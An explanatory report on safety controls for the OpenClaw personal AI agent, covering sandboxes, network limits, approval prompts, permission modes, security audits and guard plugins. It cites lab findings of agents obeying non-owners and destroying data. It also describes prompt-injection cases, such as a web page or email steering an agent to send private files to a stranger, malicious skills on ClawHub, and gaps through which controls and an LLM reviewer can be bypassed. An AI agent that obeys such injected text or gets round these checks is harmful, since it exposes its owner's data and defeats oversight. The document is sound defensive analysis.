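# Open-source tools for controlling personal AI agents, and who uses them

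## Personal AI agents and the tools people build to control them

A personal agent is an AI system that acts for one user through that user's files, accounts and messaging apps. OpenClaw, the most widely used open-source example, is a free program that runs on the user's own computer. It takes instructions over apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and can run shell commands, edit files, browse the web and send messages in the user's name. Volunteers, academics and companies have built many tools to limit, check or record what such agents do. It is hard to say how many people use these tools or how well the tools work.

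An agent differs from a chatbot mainly in where the work happens and when the user can review it. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a software bug. A chatbot suggests a fix for the user to read, while an agent goes through the code, changes it, tests the change and submits it from the user's own account, with few chances for the user to step in beforehand.

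### One request through OpenClaw

Suppose a user writes to OpenClaw on Telegram and asks it to find the plumber's invoice and send it to an accountant. The message goes first to the gateway, a single always-running process that manages all the chat connections on the machine, according to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*. The gateway checks the sender. By default, according to OpenClaw's *Security* page, a stranger who writes on most channels gets a pairing code and nothing else happens. A message from a known sender joins a session, a long-running conversation with its own saved history.

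According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, the program first assembles the context, which consists of its own standing instructions, some background files, the conversation so far, and material on the agent's skills. A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, for doing a particular task. The program then sends all of this to a large language model, usually one hosted by an outside company such as Anthropic or OpenAI.

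The model can only produce text. As freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains, that text is either a reply to the user or a tool call, a structured request to run a named tool with particular parameters. Here the first tool call would probably be an email search. OpenClaw checks the parameters against the tool's specification, runs the search, and adds the result to the conversation. The model then receives the updated conversation and produces its next output, perhaps a call to open an attachment and, after that, a call to send it. When the model produces a final reply, OpenClaw delivers it to Telegram and saves the transcript.

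The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, gives the model its tools, determines which actions are allowed and carries them out. Since the model executes nothing itself, the harness is the natural place to put a control. OpenClaw provides a hook there, `before_tool_call`, that lets add-ons inspect a tool call before it runs. If any add-on blocks the call, the others can't override it.

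### From one programmer's project to a foundation

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025 under the name Warelay. By January 2026 it was called Clawdbot. After Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, complained about its trademark, Steinberger renamed the project Moltbot on January 27 and OpenClaw three days later. In February he announced on his blog, steipete, that he was joining OpenAI and that OpenClaw would move to a foundation and stay open source. The foundation is now an American non-profit, and OpenClaw named ten full-time staff, six of them engineers, in the post introducing it. Version 2.0 followed on August 30, 2026.

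Ma and colleagues report that by that month the project had more than 370,000 stars on GitHub, the site that hosts its code. Stars are bookmarks, so they show interest in the program but are a poor measure of how many people run it.

Companies also sell personal agents, and the maker sets the controls on these. OpenAI calls its agents dots. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a separate computer and protected workspace for each dot, custom rules that users can add, and a separate check before a dot acts. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) reports a Face ID check on every purchase. Customers get these controls without having to look for them, but have to trust OpenAI that they are good enough.

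OpenClaw's *Security trust model* states that, by default, an agent with a single trusted operator may run commands on the host machine without an approval prompt (a request for the user's consent before an action). The project describes this default as an intentional choice about user experience. Owners can tighten the setting if they know it exists, and they can read and change the code of every control.

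According to the same document, the project's approach is to decide first who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and only then to think about the model, on the assumption that someone will manage to manipulate it. The document also says one gateway should serve one person, or a team whose members trust each other. Anyone who can message an agent with tools can use all the authority its owner gave it.

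### Five sources of harm

An agent can cause harm by mistake, without any attacker. A chatbot that misreads a request gives a poor answer, but Ma and colleagues point out that an agent making the same mistake can read files the user never meant to expose, use up an allowance the user cannot replenish, or permanently delete work. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, cite laboratory experiments by Shapira and colleagues in which OpenClaw agents obeyed people who were not their owners and carried out destructive actions on the system.

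Prompt injection is text in an email, web page or file that an agent wrongly follows as an instruction. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a summary of an email and the agent forwards the user's files to a stranger. This can happen because, in the loop described above, the user's request and the contents of the email reach the model in the same stretch of text. OpenClaw marks outside content as untrusted, but it closes reports of prompt injection without action unless the attack also gets past a policy, a login or a sandbox. That seems fair for a project that does not make the models, but it means owners depend heavily on whatever other controls they have set up.

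Malicious skills reach users through ClawHub, the public registry where people share skills and plugins. Qu and colleagues describe a campaign, ClawHavoc, that planted over 1,000 skills there to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Many posed as trading or productivity tools. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,184 malicious skills have been found on ClawHub. Skills with careless security flaws are far more common than malicious ones. An audit of 42,447 skills, also cited by Qu and colleagues, found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them. ClawHub scans uploads, but according to OpenClaw's own *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, nothing isolates an installed skill from the agent's privileges. Plugins are even riskier because they load into the gateway process itself.

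A gateway is exposed when people elsewhere on a network can reach it. An ordinary installation accepts connections only from its own machine, but the project's container images (ready-made packages that many people use on rented servers) accept outside connections by default. The documentation tells owners to add authentication. Anyone who authenticates is trusted across the whole gateway, so a weak or missing password can give an outsider access to all of it. Flaws in the program make exposure more dangerous, and Niu and colleagues count over 130 disclosed in OpenClaw in 2026 alone.

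Leaked credentials are a fifth problem. Gruber and Hilgert installed OpenClaw on a virtual machine, carried out a series of actions, and compared copies of the disk before and after each one. They found nearly everything of interest in one hidden folder: the keys for the model provider, the logins for chat apps, the agent's memory, and full transcripts of what it said and did. That folder is as useful to a thief as to an investigator. OpenClaw's threat model still lists encrypting stored tokens as a recommendation. Credentials can also leak through the agent's replies, outgoing messages or logs. A leak often results from one of the other four problems, but it belongs in its own category because a stolen key keeps working after the owner uninstalls OpenClaw, until someone revokes it.

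### The control tools and their builders

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks an agent can reach. Its limits on network access are called egress control. Permission rules define what an agent may do, using allowlists of permitted commands, paths or addresses, denylists of forbidden ones, and approval prompts for cases in between. Many agents also have an auto-approve setting, often called YOLO mode, which skips some or all of the prompts. A guard plugin is an add-on that inspects an agent's inputs or actions while it runs and can warn, block or ask. A skill scanner checks a skill for signs of danger before anyone installs it. Logs record what the agent did, and audits check how its owner has configured it. OpenClaw has a built-in command for audits, `openclaw security audit`, and Gruber and Hilgert have released an open-source tool that extracts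 an agent's traces from a disk.

None of these covers all five sources of harm. A skill scanner does not help when the agent misunderstands its owner. A sandbox limits damage from both mistakes and attacks, but it will not stop the agent from emailing a private file if sending email is part of its job.

Qu and colleagues make this complaint more formally. They define four properties that a secure agent would need. Every action should trace back to an instruction from the real user, sensitive data should go only where it is allowed, irrelevant text should not influence the agent's judgement, and every tool should do only what it is declared to do. They then rate five defences for OpenClaw (NemoClaw, IronClaw, SeClaw, SafeClaw-R and SecureClaw) and find that none achieves full coverage. Their standard is strict, since "full" means provable enforcement, and they based the ratings on analysing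 designs, not running attacks. Still, the finding is a useful warning about products described as "secure", because the descriptions rarely state what the products protect against.

Several groups build these tools. The OpenClaw project ships the sandbox, the approval prompts and the audit command. Independent developers have published guard plugins such as OpenClaw Safety Guardian and ClawBands, and security start-ups publish both scanners and guard plugins. Academics also contribute. *ClawKeeper* (2026) presents a combined scanner, auditor and guard, and describes the existing open-source plugins as fragmented, with basic monitoring but no protection for critical configuration files. ClawKeeper competes with those plugins, but its criticism is specific enough for anyone to check.

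Large firms also contribute. NVIDIA's NemoClaw installs OpenClaw and a secure runtime with one command. According to OpenClaw, Tencent has added full-time maintainers who work on security, stability and ClawHub; Red Hat has a dedicated team that includes a core maintainer; and OpenAI has supplied its Codex Security product to harden the platform.

"Grassroots" is therefore a rather loose description. Steinberger still makes the technical decisions for the non-profit while leading a team inside OpenAI. OpenAI is a major donor to the foundation and sells dots, which compete with OpenClaw for the same users. Volunteer maintainers work alongside people on corporate salaries, sometimes on the same code. This makes many of the tools impractical to sort by who paid for them. A more practical test is whether an owner can get the tool for free, read its code and change it. A hobbyist's plugin and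 NVIDIA's NemoClaw both pass this test, but the Face ID check on a dot's purchases doesn't.

### Installed, switched on, working

The adoption gap is the difference between how many people run agents and how many run them under working controls. A single number would not show where people drop out, so it is better to ask separately whether a control is installed, whether it is switched on, and whether it works. Losses compound across these steps. If half of all owners install a guard plugin and half of those leave it on, the plugin can protect at most a quarter of owners, however well it performs in a laboratory.

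Download and star counts are some evidence of whether people have installed a control. They are most informative for add-ons, which owners must download separately, although one person can account for many downloads. Asking whether a control is installed is nearly meaningless for those that come with OpenClaw, such as the approval system, because every owner already has them on disk.

Whether a control is on depends on the owner's settings. Documentation and source code show the defaults, which apply unless the owner changes them. Configuration files, internet scans and usage logs show what people run, but each covers an unrepresentative group of owners. An internet scan, for instance, finds only gateways exposed to the internet, so it misses every owner who kept the safer default of not exposing theirs.

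Controlled tests are the main evidence on whether a control works. Researchers attack an agent with the control on and off, then compare the attack success rate (the share of attacks that achieve their harmful effect) and the utility (the share of legitimate tasks the agent still completes). Audits and advisories (published notices of security flaws) add evidence about defects in the tools themselves. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (2026) examined ten security mechanisms across 40 harnesses for coding agents, which are closely related to personal agents, and recorded whether each mechanism existed and how the harness set it by default. It then tested nine of the mechanisms against attacks in six harnesses. Some attacks took effect even with a mechanism on, through routes it did not cover, so whether a control works is a separate question from whether it exists or is on by default. A control's effect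 can also depend on the underlying model. Niu and colleagues found that SeClaw, a hardened variant of OpenClaw, made a large difference with one model and almost none with another.

Issue trackers, forum posts and incident reports touch on all three questions. A good incident report can establish that a control was missing, turned off, or turned on but ineffective. However, it covers only one case and doesn't count the owners who had no incident. Forum posts are much more numerous but have a similar problem. Ma and colleagues used a language model to classify 73,093 first-person Reddit posts about OpenClaw, and found that when users described supervising the agent, what they cared about mostly went unmet. This is good evidence of frustration among people who post on Reddit, but much weaker evidence of which settings they or anyone else had chosen.

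## Documentation and code: sandboxes and network limits

OpenClaw includes a sandbox, but it is off by default. Without it, any command the model requests runs directly on the owner's computer and can usually open whatever the owner can, including documents, photos and saved passwords. The project's documentation and release notes describe how the sandbox should work, but not how many owners use it or how well it resists attacks.

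### How a container limits a command

A sandbox is usually a container, a group of processes that the operating system confines to its own small portion of the machine. OpenClaw creates containers with a program called Docker unless the owner picks something else. Suppose the sandbox is on and the model requests a shell command that prints the file `tax-return.txt` from the owner's Documents folder.

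The gateway, which stays outside the container, receives the request and checks whether the owner's rules allow shell commands. If they do and the agent has no container yet, the gateway has Docker create one from an image, a template that holds a minimal Linux system. The image described in OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* has a few programs, such as Python and Git. Docker uses a Linux feature called namespaces to give the container its own file tree, list of running processes and network connections. The command then runs inside the container and fails, because the owner's Documents folder is not in that file tree. The gateway returns the error message to the model, like any other tool result.

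The container also has read-only system files and no network connection, according to OpenClaw's *Docker backend*. Docker removes the special privileges Linux can grant to a process, such as the right to change network settings, and a flag stops programs from gaining new privileges after they start. A command that goes wrong can therefore do little damage outside its working folder.

A container shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a serious kernel flaw could let a process escape the container. OpenClaw describes its sandbox as "not a perfect security boundary" and recommends it mainly as a way to limit the damage "when the model does something dumb".

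OpenClaw's gateway and plugins run on the host, outside the container. Owners can permit "elevated" commands, which also run outside the sandbox. They can mount extra host folders inside the container too, and OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* warns that these are writable unless the owner specifies otherwise. OpenClaw refuses to mount system folders and folders that usually hold credentials, such as `~/.ssh`. It also refuses to mount folders outside the workspace unless the owner sets an option whose name begins with `dangerously`.

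Turning the sandbox on takes some work. People who installed OpenClaw through npm, a common package manager, have to build the sandbox image themselves, and sandboxed commands fail with an instruction to build it until they do. The standard image lacks Node.js, which some skills need, and installing anything inside the container fails because it has no network access. For a hobbyist who wants an agent to sort invoices, this may be enough reason to leave the sandbox off.

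### Four settings

| Setting | What it controls | Options | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | Which sessions run in a sandbox | `off`, `non-main`, `all` | `off` |
| Scope | How many containers there are | `session`, `agent`, `shared` | `agent` |
| Workspace access | Whether the sandbox includes the agent's working folder | `none`, `ro` (read-only), `rw` (read and write) | `none` |
| Network | What the container can connect to | `none`, or a network the owner chooses | `none` |

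Only the first of these defaults is permissive, so an owner who sets the mode to `all` and changes nothing else gets a fairly strict sandbox.

The middle option for the mode, `non-main`, sandboxes group chats and channels but not the main session, which is normally the owner's own conversation with the agent. It therefore gives some protection against other people in a group chat. It protects much less against prompt injection, because owners often ask the agent to summarize an email or web page in the main session, where commands still run on the host.

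Under the default scope, each agent has one container, so files from one conversation can turn up in the next. `session` gives every conversation its own container, although conversations still share files if the owner has mounted the workspace. `shared` puts all sandboxed sessions in one container and ignores some of the settings for individual agents. OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* recommends the default scope or `session` for keeping agents apart.

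The workspace is the folder where an agent keeps its files. With access set to `none`, the agent gets a separate folder inside the sandbox. OpenClaw copies incoming attachments and any skills the agent may use into that folder. The `ro` setting lets the agent read the real workspace but disables the tools for writing files, and `rw` allows both reading and writing. An agent with read-only access can still disclose the files it reads.

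The network setting applies to commands in the container but not to the gateway, which makes its own connections to fetch web pages, call the model and deliver messages. The optional sandboxed browser also needs a network, because OpenClaw has to connect to it to control it. OpenClaw gives the browser its own container and network, so an agent can browse the web even when its shell has no network access.

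### The default, version by version

Accounts of OpenClaw disagree about whether the sandbox is on by default, but the official documentation is consistent. In May 2026 OpenClaw described sandboxing as off by default, and the documentation shipped with OpenClaw 2026.6.9 has the same sentence. The July settings reference lists the mode as `off`. OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, the release notes for August's version 2.0, states that "direct execution remains the default".

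The confusion may come from the older documentation, which describes `non-main` as the "default if you want normal chats on host". In context, this is a suggestion for owners who have already decided to use a sandbox. The May documentation also ends with a short example that turns sandboxing on using `non-main`. Someone who copied the example or skimmed the page could easily conclude that OpenClaw sandboxes group chats by default.

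Rudolph (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, counts 933 contributors to version 2.0 and more than 16,000 pull requests (proposed changes to the code), about half of all the pull requests the project had ever accepted. Some of the changes to isolation take effect without any action by the owner. OpenClaw now suppresses Git hooks (scripts that a code repository can run automatically) in the working copies it manages. It also ties each sandbox to the workspace that owns the task, so a task can't reuse another workspace's sandbox.

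Other changes are off by default. Owners can choose to give each agent session that runs on a second machine its own container. Administrators can also assign different roles to people who share a gateway, and a role can require a sandbox. This requirement is stricter than the ordinary modes because elevated commands don't work in such a session, and if the sandbox fails to start, OpenClaw blocks the command instead of running it on the host. Each guest who must use a sandbox gets a separate one and can share a workspace only as read-only. According to the release notes, however, this separation does not extend to further sessions that the guest's agent starts.

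Most of this helps teams, but Pogorelec (2026) stresses in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* that the project does not consider its sharing controls a security boundary. A single owner who upgraded in August and changed no settings still had an agent that ran commands directly on the computer.

By September, the documentation included Podman as another sandbox option for owners. Podman is an alternative to Docker that can run without administrator rights. OpenClaw's *Podman backend* reuses the Docker settings but does not support the sandboxed browser.

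### fs-safe and Proxyline

A container confines the commands an agent runs. OpenClaw also has two components that limit its own code, and a post on the project's security plans openly describes what those components can't do.

The first, fs-safe, is a library of file operations that stay inside a chosen folder. For example, if a plugin tries to save a download in its own workspace, but the file's name would put it elsewhere on the disk, fs-safe blocks the write, whether the name came from a bug or was chosen deliberately. Plugin authors can use the library instead of writing these checks themselves, which they might well get wrong.

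fs-safe protects only code that uses it. OpenClaw says the library "is not a sandbox" and that a plugin with permission to run shell commands can still run any command. The project wants plugins on ClawHub to use fs-safe as normal practice, and would eventually count it against a plugin if its code bypasses the library. The notes for version 2.0 disclose a related weakness in OpenClaw's file checks. The program checks where a path leads before using it, but the path can change in the brief moment between the check and the use.

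Proxyline sends OpenClaw's ordinary web requests through a proxy, a server that passes each request on or refuses it. OpenClaw first tried checking each web address before fetching it, but the machine behind an address can change between the check and the request. A proxy can apply its rules when it connects.

Proxyline does not block traffic itself. The owner has to supply a proxy and write its rules. OpenClaw routes traffic from the gateway and a few other processes through the proxy only once it has a valid proxy address. The command `openclaw proxy validate` tests whether the proxy allows a permitted site and blocks a forbidden one.

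According to the post, several kinds of traffic can bypass Proxyline, including connections from child processes that are not part of OpenClaw. A shell command is a child process, so with the sandbox off, an owner could set up Proxyline and a strict proxy and still have an agent whose shell commands connect to any address. Proxyline and the container's network setting cover different traffic, so an owner who wants to control both kinds needs to use both tools.

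The post suggests blocking private networks, the machine itself, and the internal addresses where cloud servers get their credentials. These rules protect other systems near the agent, but they would not stop the agent from sending a file to a public website. To prevent that, the owner would need an allowlist.

### Designs that isolate from the start

Other projects make isolation part of the installation, so the owner does not have to find a setting for it. NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs all of OpenClaw, including its gateway, in a sandbox. A companion program, OpenShell, enforces a policy file that covers files and network connections. NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026) explains that if the agent tries to contact a site the policy file does not list, OpenShell holds the request and shows it to the owner, whose approval lasts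 for the session. To allow the site permanently, the owner edits the policy file and runs the setup again.

NVIDIA overstates these guardrails when it calls them "comprehensive". The permitted destinations include GitHub, ClawHub, the npm registry and Telegram, and some of these accept uploads and messages as well as downloads. Owners choose between three levels of access during setup. The default, Balanced, adds more software registries and Brave search, while Open adds Slack, Discord, Jira and Outlook. NVIDIA lists Telegram both among the basic permissions and among those that Open adds, so owners would need to check the policy file to see which levels allow it.

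OpenClaw's documentation also describes running the whole gateway in a container. This protects the host from flaws in the gateway, which the ordinary sandbox does not do. But the two kinds of isolation are awkward to combine, because a gateway in a container needs control of the host's Docker to create sandboxes for its agents, which amounts to control of the host.

A virtual machine offers a stronger boundary than a container because it has its own kernel. In a post about its own product, Docker (2026) describes running OpenClaw in a small virtual machine whose network proxy can refuse connections to arbitrary sites. The proxy also holds the owner's keys for services such as Anthropic and adds them to outgoing requests, so the agent can use the keys without having a copy to leak.

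*Docker Sandbox* documents a community project that gives an agent two containers. Commands that need GitHub run in a container with a network connection and a GitHub login, while the tool for reading files runs in a container with neither. NanoClaw, a much smaller alternative to OpenClaw, runs its agents in containers by default and lets them see only the folders the owner mounts. Cloudflare's Moltworker runs the agent in a container on Cloudflare's servers instead of on the owner's computer. The agent then cannot read the owner's local files, but it can still use every account the owner connects to it.

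Most of these designs that restrict the network start with a short list of permitted sites and leave the owner to extend it. University of Cambridge guidance on Docker's sandboxes recommends this as a precaution against prompt injection. The university's developers keep the list with a project's code, where a colleague sees each new address before it takes effect. An individual owner has no colleague to check the list and may approve whatever the agent needs to finish the job.

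### A web page and a private file

Suppose an owner asks the agent to summarise a web page. The page contains a prompt injection, an instruction to find the owner's tax return and send it to a stranger. On an OpenClaw installation with default settings, neither the sandbox nor the network rules prevent the agent from opening the page, reading the file and sending it.

File isolation can stop the agent from reading the tax return. With the mode set to `all` and workspace access set to `none`, the agent's commands and file tools can't reach the Documents folder. With `non-main` they still can, because the request came from the owner's main session. If the return is in the workspace, the agent can still read it with read-only access. There may also be other copies. If the owner once sent the return to the agent for checking, OpenClaw will have copied it into the sandbox. If the accountant emailed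 it, an agent with access to the mailbox can read it there without any access to the disk.

Egress control can stop the agent from sending the file. A command in a container without a network can't upload anything, but the gateway can still fetch pages and deliver messages. A proxy with an allowlist would limit the gateway too, but it would make the agent much less useful, since the owner wants summaries of pages that nobody has listed in advance. NemoClaw prompts the owner for approval instead. The owner would approve the site with the article. If the agent then tried to contact the stranger's server, the owner would see a second request, for an address unrelated to the article, and an attentive owner would refuse it. But approving a site allows anything the agent does there, so approval doesn't help if the stranger controls the site with the article.

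Keeping credentials away from the agent protects against a different loss, the theft of the keys themselves. Under Docker's design, an instruction to send the stranger the owner's Anthropic key would fail because the agent does not have the key. This does not protect the tax return, which is not a credential. An agent can also misuse a key it can't see, because the proxy adds the key to any request to a permitted site, including harmful ones.

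Version 2.0 of OpenClaw has a similar feature, the Secret Store, which can insert a protected password or key into a request to an approved address without showing it to the model. It works only for certain encrypted web requests made by commands on the gateway's machine, and does not work for commands in containers, among other exceptions. OpenClaw does not encrypt the stored values on disk. The agent's commands can read a second category of stored value and print it or send it elsewhere.

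Giving the agent that reads web pages no access to private files or email would help more. OpenClaw's documentation includes two sample profiles along these lines. The `family` profile lets an agent read files in its workspace but not run commands or use a browser. The `public` profile lets an agent send chat messages but not access files or the shell. Either profile would block the theft, but neither lets the agent open a web page, so it couldn't do what the owner asked.

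An owner could instead run two agents, one for the web and one for private files and email. By default, however, agents on the same gateway can send each other messages, and an agent outside the sandbox can read the conversations of one inside it. Text from the web page could therefore reach the agent that has the tax return. OpenClaw advises owners who want their agents separate to change both settings.

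Email is the hardest part of the problem because an agent that sends it already has the login and a permitted connection to the mail server. Messages to the accountant and to the stranger leave through that same server, so a rule about network addresses can't block one without blocking the other. Chat apps have the same weakness. According to OpenClaw, an agent with the message tool can by default send to other conversations and other chat services, so a request made on Telegram could end with a file going to someone on WhatsApp. Owners can confine the agent to the current conversation, where it could still send them the summary. For email, they would need a list of permitted recipients or an approval prompt that shows the recipient and any attachments.

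## Documentation and code: approval prompts, permission rules and guard plugins

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, while approval prompts and permission rules let the owner decide which actions it may take. OpenClaw has both prompts and rules, but an ordinary installation runs commands on the owner's computer without asking. The stricter settings are well documented but complicated, and owners can easily turn on a check without realizing that another setting overrides it.

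### A command on its way to the shell

Suppose an owner writes "clear out the 2019 invoices" on Telegram, and the model requests the shell command `rm -r ~/invoices/2019`, which deletes that folder.

OpenClaw first checks each tool call against its tool policy, which lists the tools that each agent may or may not use. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, this check is separate from the rules about individual shell commands, so an agent limited to messaging tools can't use the shell tool, `exec`, to run `rm` even if those rules would permit it. Any guard plugins then inspect the call.

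The rules about commands come next, and apply only when the command will run on a real machine (the gateway's own computer or another one paired with it) rather than in a sandbox container. The security setting has three values: `deny` blocks every command, `allowlist` permits those on the owner's list, and `full` permits everything. The ask setting determines when to prompt the owner: never (`off`), when a command is not on the list (`on-miss`), or every time (`always`). The defaults are `full` and `off`, so OpenClaw deletes the folder immediately.

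OpenClaw now recommends a single setting that combines the two. OpenClaw's *Permission modes* lists five values:

| Mode | Command on the allowlist | Any other command |
|---|---|---|
| `deny` | Blocked | Blocked |
| `allowlist` | Runs | Blocked without a prompt |
| `ask` | Runs | Owner gets a prompt |
| `auto` | Runs | A language model allows it, refuses it or passes it to the owner |
| `full` (the default) | Runs | Runs |

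These rules are stored in both OpenClaw's main configuration and a separate record on the machine that runs the commands. The stricter of the two normally applies. `openclaw exec-policy show` displays the rules in effect, and `openclaw exec-policy preset cautious` changes both so that the owner gets a prompt for any unlisted command. The owner has to stop the gateway before using the preset.

Under `ask`, OpenClaw pauses the agent and sends the owner an approval prompt. The owner can answer in OpenClaw's browser interface, in its Mac or phone apps, or in the chat itself, by pressing a button or typing `/approve` with the request's ID and a decision. On iMessage, a "like" reaction approves one run and a "dislike" refuses it. Prompts expire after 30 minutes by default, according to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals — advanced*, and OpenClaw then refuses the command. By default, it also refuses if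 no app is available to show the prompt.

Parts of OpenClaw's design are meant to prevent false approvals. On a Mac, the owner has to press Command-Return, not just Return, to approve a command. To stop an agent that controls the screen from approving its own request, OpenClaw hides the approval panel from the agent's screenshots and blocks the agent's clicks and typing while a request is waiting. These protections do not cover browser automation, so OpenClaw advises against combining approval prompts with unrestricted computer use for a model the owner doesn't trust.

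A command can also change after the owner approves it, for instance if someone edits the script it runs. OpenClaw rechecks the program, the working folder and, where it can, the script file before running the command, and refuses to run it if any of them have changed.

### Allow once and allow always

`allow-once` lets a command run once. `allow-always` saves a rule, which for an ordinary shell command covers only the same command with the same arguments in the same folder. For example, a rule that allows a command to delete the 2019 invoices does not let it delete the 2020 ones. Rules saved before version 2026.8.1 were not tied to a folder, and OpenClaw ignores them after an upgrade.

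Rules that owners write by hand are usually broader. An entry that names only `git` covers every Git command, including those that discard work or upload it. Owners can restrict an entry to certain arguments, but the restriction has no effect if another entry lists the same program without one.

"Always" means something else for other kinds of request. For a scheduled job, OpenClaw ties the approval to that job and that exact command, and cancels it if the owner makes a substantial change to the job. In sessions that use OpenAI's Codex, a saved approval for some tools from outside servers covers any arguments, so if the tool publishes web pages, the owner has approved every page it publishes. For prompts from plugins, OpenClaw's *Plugin permission requests* says that `allow-always` lasts only if the plugin's author wrote code to remember it. Otherwise, the next call prompts again.

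The prompt for a scheduled job states what "always" will cover. Where a prompt doesn't, `allow-once` is the safer answer.

### Why the first word is not enough

A rule that checks only the first word of a command will sometimes permit things the owner never intended, because one line can contain several commands and one program can start another. An owner might reasonably allow `echo`, which prints text, but the rule would then also permit `echo done && rm -r ~/invoices`, which deletes the invoices folder.

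OpenClaw splits such a line and requires every part to be on the allowlist. It also looks inside common wrappers (programs that run another command). According to the project, a policy that recognises `rm` but can't see it inside a wrapper "is not a policy users should trust". If an owner chooses `allow-always` for a command inside one of the simpler wrappers, OpenClaw bases the rule on the inner program, because a rule for the wrapper could permit almost anything.

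When OpenClaw can't determine what a command will do, it generally refuses to run it or asks for approval. This makes some routine shell tasks less convenient. For example, allowlist rules can't approve a command that sends its output to a file. A few simple text tools, such as `head` and `wc`, don't need an allowlist entry, but only when they process text from another command and don't open files.

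Programming languages are harder to restrict, since a Python program can do nearly anything and its code can be part of the command itself. An allowlist entry for `python3` with no limit on arguments therefore permits nearly everything. OpenClaw's `strictInlineEval` setting requires a review of commands that OpenClaw recognises as containing code, but it is off by default. Even with it on, OpenClaw does not analyse what a saved script does when it runs. OpenClaw recommends sandboxing to owners who need a strong boundary.

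The owner has to understand the command too. OpenClaw can highlight the programs it finds in a long command, so an `rm` in the middle stands out in the browser prompt. The highlighting is also off by default, which seems strange for a feature that changes only how the prompt looks.

### Contextual approval

A fixed list permits, blocks or prompts for a command regardless of what the owner asked for. Deleting the 2019 invoices is fine if the owner asked the agent to clear them out, but alarming if the owner asked it to summarise a web page. Too many prompts lead people to approve without reading or to switch prompts off, a problem OpenClaw acknowledges.

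Contextual approval tries to judge whether an action fits the current task. OpenClaw describes its work on this as an experiment. The closest documented setting is `auto` mode, in which a language model reviews commands that are not on the list. The reviewer can allow a low- or medium-risk command to run once, or refuse and give the agent a reason, so that the agent can try something safer or ask the owner. If the reviewer is unsure or fails, or refuses three times in a row on the gateway, the owner gets a prompt. Some commands always go to the owner because OpenClaw can't determine exactly which programs they will run.

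`auto` mode should reduce the number of prompts considerably, and OpenClaw recommends it for coding agents. But the reviewer is a language model and can misjudge a command. Text that misled the agent could also mislead the reviewer, if the reviewer sees it. A fixed list is more predictable, and the owner can read it in advance. Even a low-risk command, such as moving some photos to another folder, can be one the owner would have refused.

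### What Full Access permits

Owners can also choose a permission mode for an individual session. OpenClaw's *Session permission modes* describes four, which the menu labels "Read only", "Ask me", "Auto-review" and "Full access". If an owner chooses none, the general settings apply. In August, OpenClaw's *Permission modes* stated that these settings amount to full access unless they are restrictive or a sandbox is in use. The menu now shows this as "Default (Full Access)".

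Under this default, an agent can run any command and open or change any file that the owner's account can, with no prompt and no reviewer. It can also request lasting changes to OpenClaw itself, such as installing plugins and configuring services, through a tool named `openclaw`. With Full Access, OpenClaw applies permitted changes automatically. An owner who wants to approve them first has to set `tools.openclaw.autoApproveChanges` to `false`.

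Sandboxes and bans on particular tools still apply, and an agent can't approve an increase in its own authority to make changes. But even if the owner removes the shell tool, the agent can still request a change that lets code run on the computer, such as a new plugin, if someone has explicitly selected Full Access for the session. Only an administrator can select Full Access, which also overrides stricter rules in the approvals record on the machine.

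OpenClaw's documentation is inconsistent about whether the tool for editing files with patches can write outside the workspace by default. OpenClaw describes the tool as free to do so, but in September it described the same tool as confined to the workspace. The difference hardly matters while the shell is unrestricted, since a shell command can write to the same files. But an owner who has blocked the shell and kept the patch tool should set the limit explicitly.

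The OpenClaw project calls its defaults "conservative", which is a fair description of the limits on who can contact the agent but a poor one of the limits on what the agent may do at its owner's request.

### The security audit

The command `openclaw security audit` compares an installation's settings and files with a list of known problems. OpenClaw's *Security audit checks* lists more than 100 possible findings. Some concern a single setting, such as a gateway password shorter than 24 characters or a configuration folder that syncs to Dropbox. The more useful ones concern combinations of settings. For example, an owner might have good reasons to open a group chat to anyone or to give an agent shell access, but doing both lets strangers run commands, which the audit can rate as critical.

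The audit also flags settings that have no effect. It warns owners who have configured Docker for a sandbox but left the sandbox off, or who have disabled the file-editing tools but left the shell able to edit the same files.

The plain command reads settings and file permissions. With `--deep`, it also contacts the running gateway and scans the code of plugins and skills for suspicious patterns. The scan covers up to 500 source files per plugin or skill, warns when it reaches that limit, and skips files over one megabyte.

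Adding `--fix` repairs much less than the audit finds. The 15 findings that OpenClaw marks as automatically fixable all concern file permissions, such as credentials that other users of the computer can read. According to OpenClaw's *Security CLI*, the option also changes common group-chat settings from open to an allowlist. It does not replace passwords or keys, disable tools, change network exposure or remove plugins. These limits are sensible, because changing any of those automatically could break a working agent or lock out its owner. But someone who runs only `--fix` may still have a gateway on the public internet with no password.

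The audit can warn that commands run without restrictions, but OpenClaw's *Running the security audit* calls this "the chosen default" and advises owners to tighten it only if they need approvals or an allowlist. Owners can also suppress findings they accept. The agent can change these suppressions with a shell command, subject to the usual approval rules, which by default don't require a prompt. The report always shows that suppressions exist, and the owner cannot hide that notice.

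### Instructions, hooks and watchers

Guard plugins add their own checks, and they vary greatly in where they act. For example, ClawKeeper, the research project that combines a scanner, an auditor and a guard, works at three levels.

The simplest level is a skill containing written safety rules, which the model reads along with the rest of its context. Earlier safety skills mostly assumed Linux. *ClawKeeper* includes rules for Windows and for the chat app Feishu, where an agent might send private information to the wrong person. A skill is easy to install and edit, and it can express rules that are difficult to program, such as "don't share client details outside the company".

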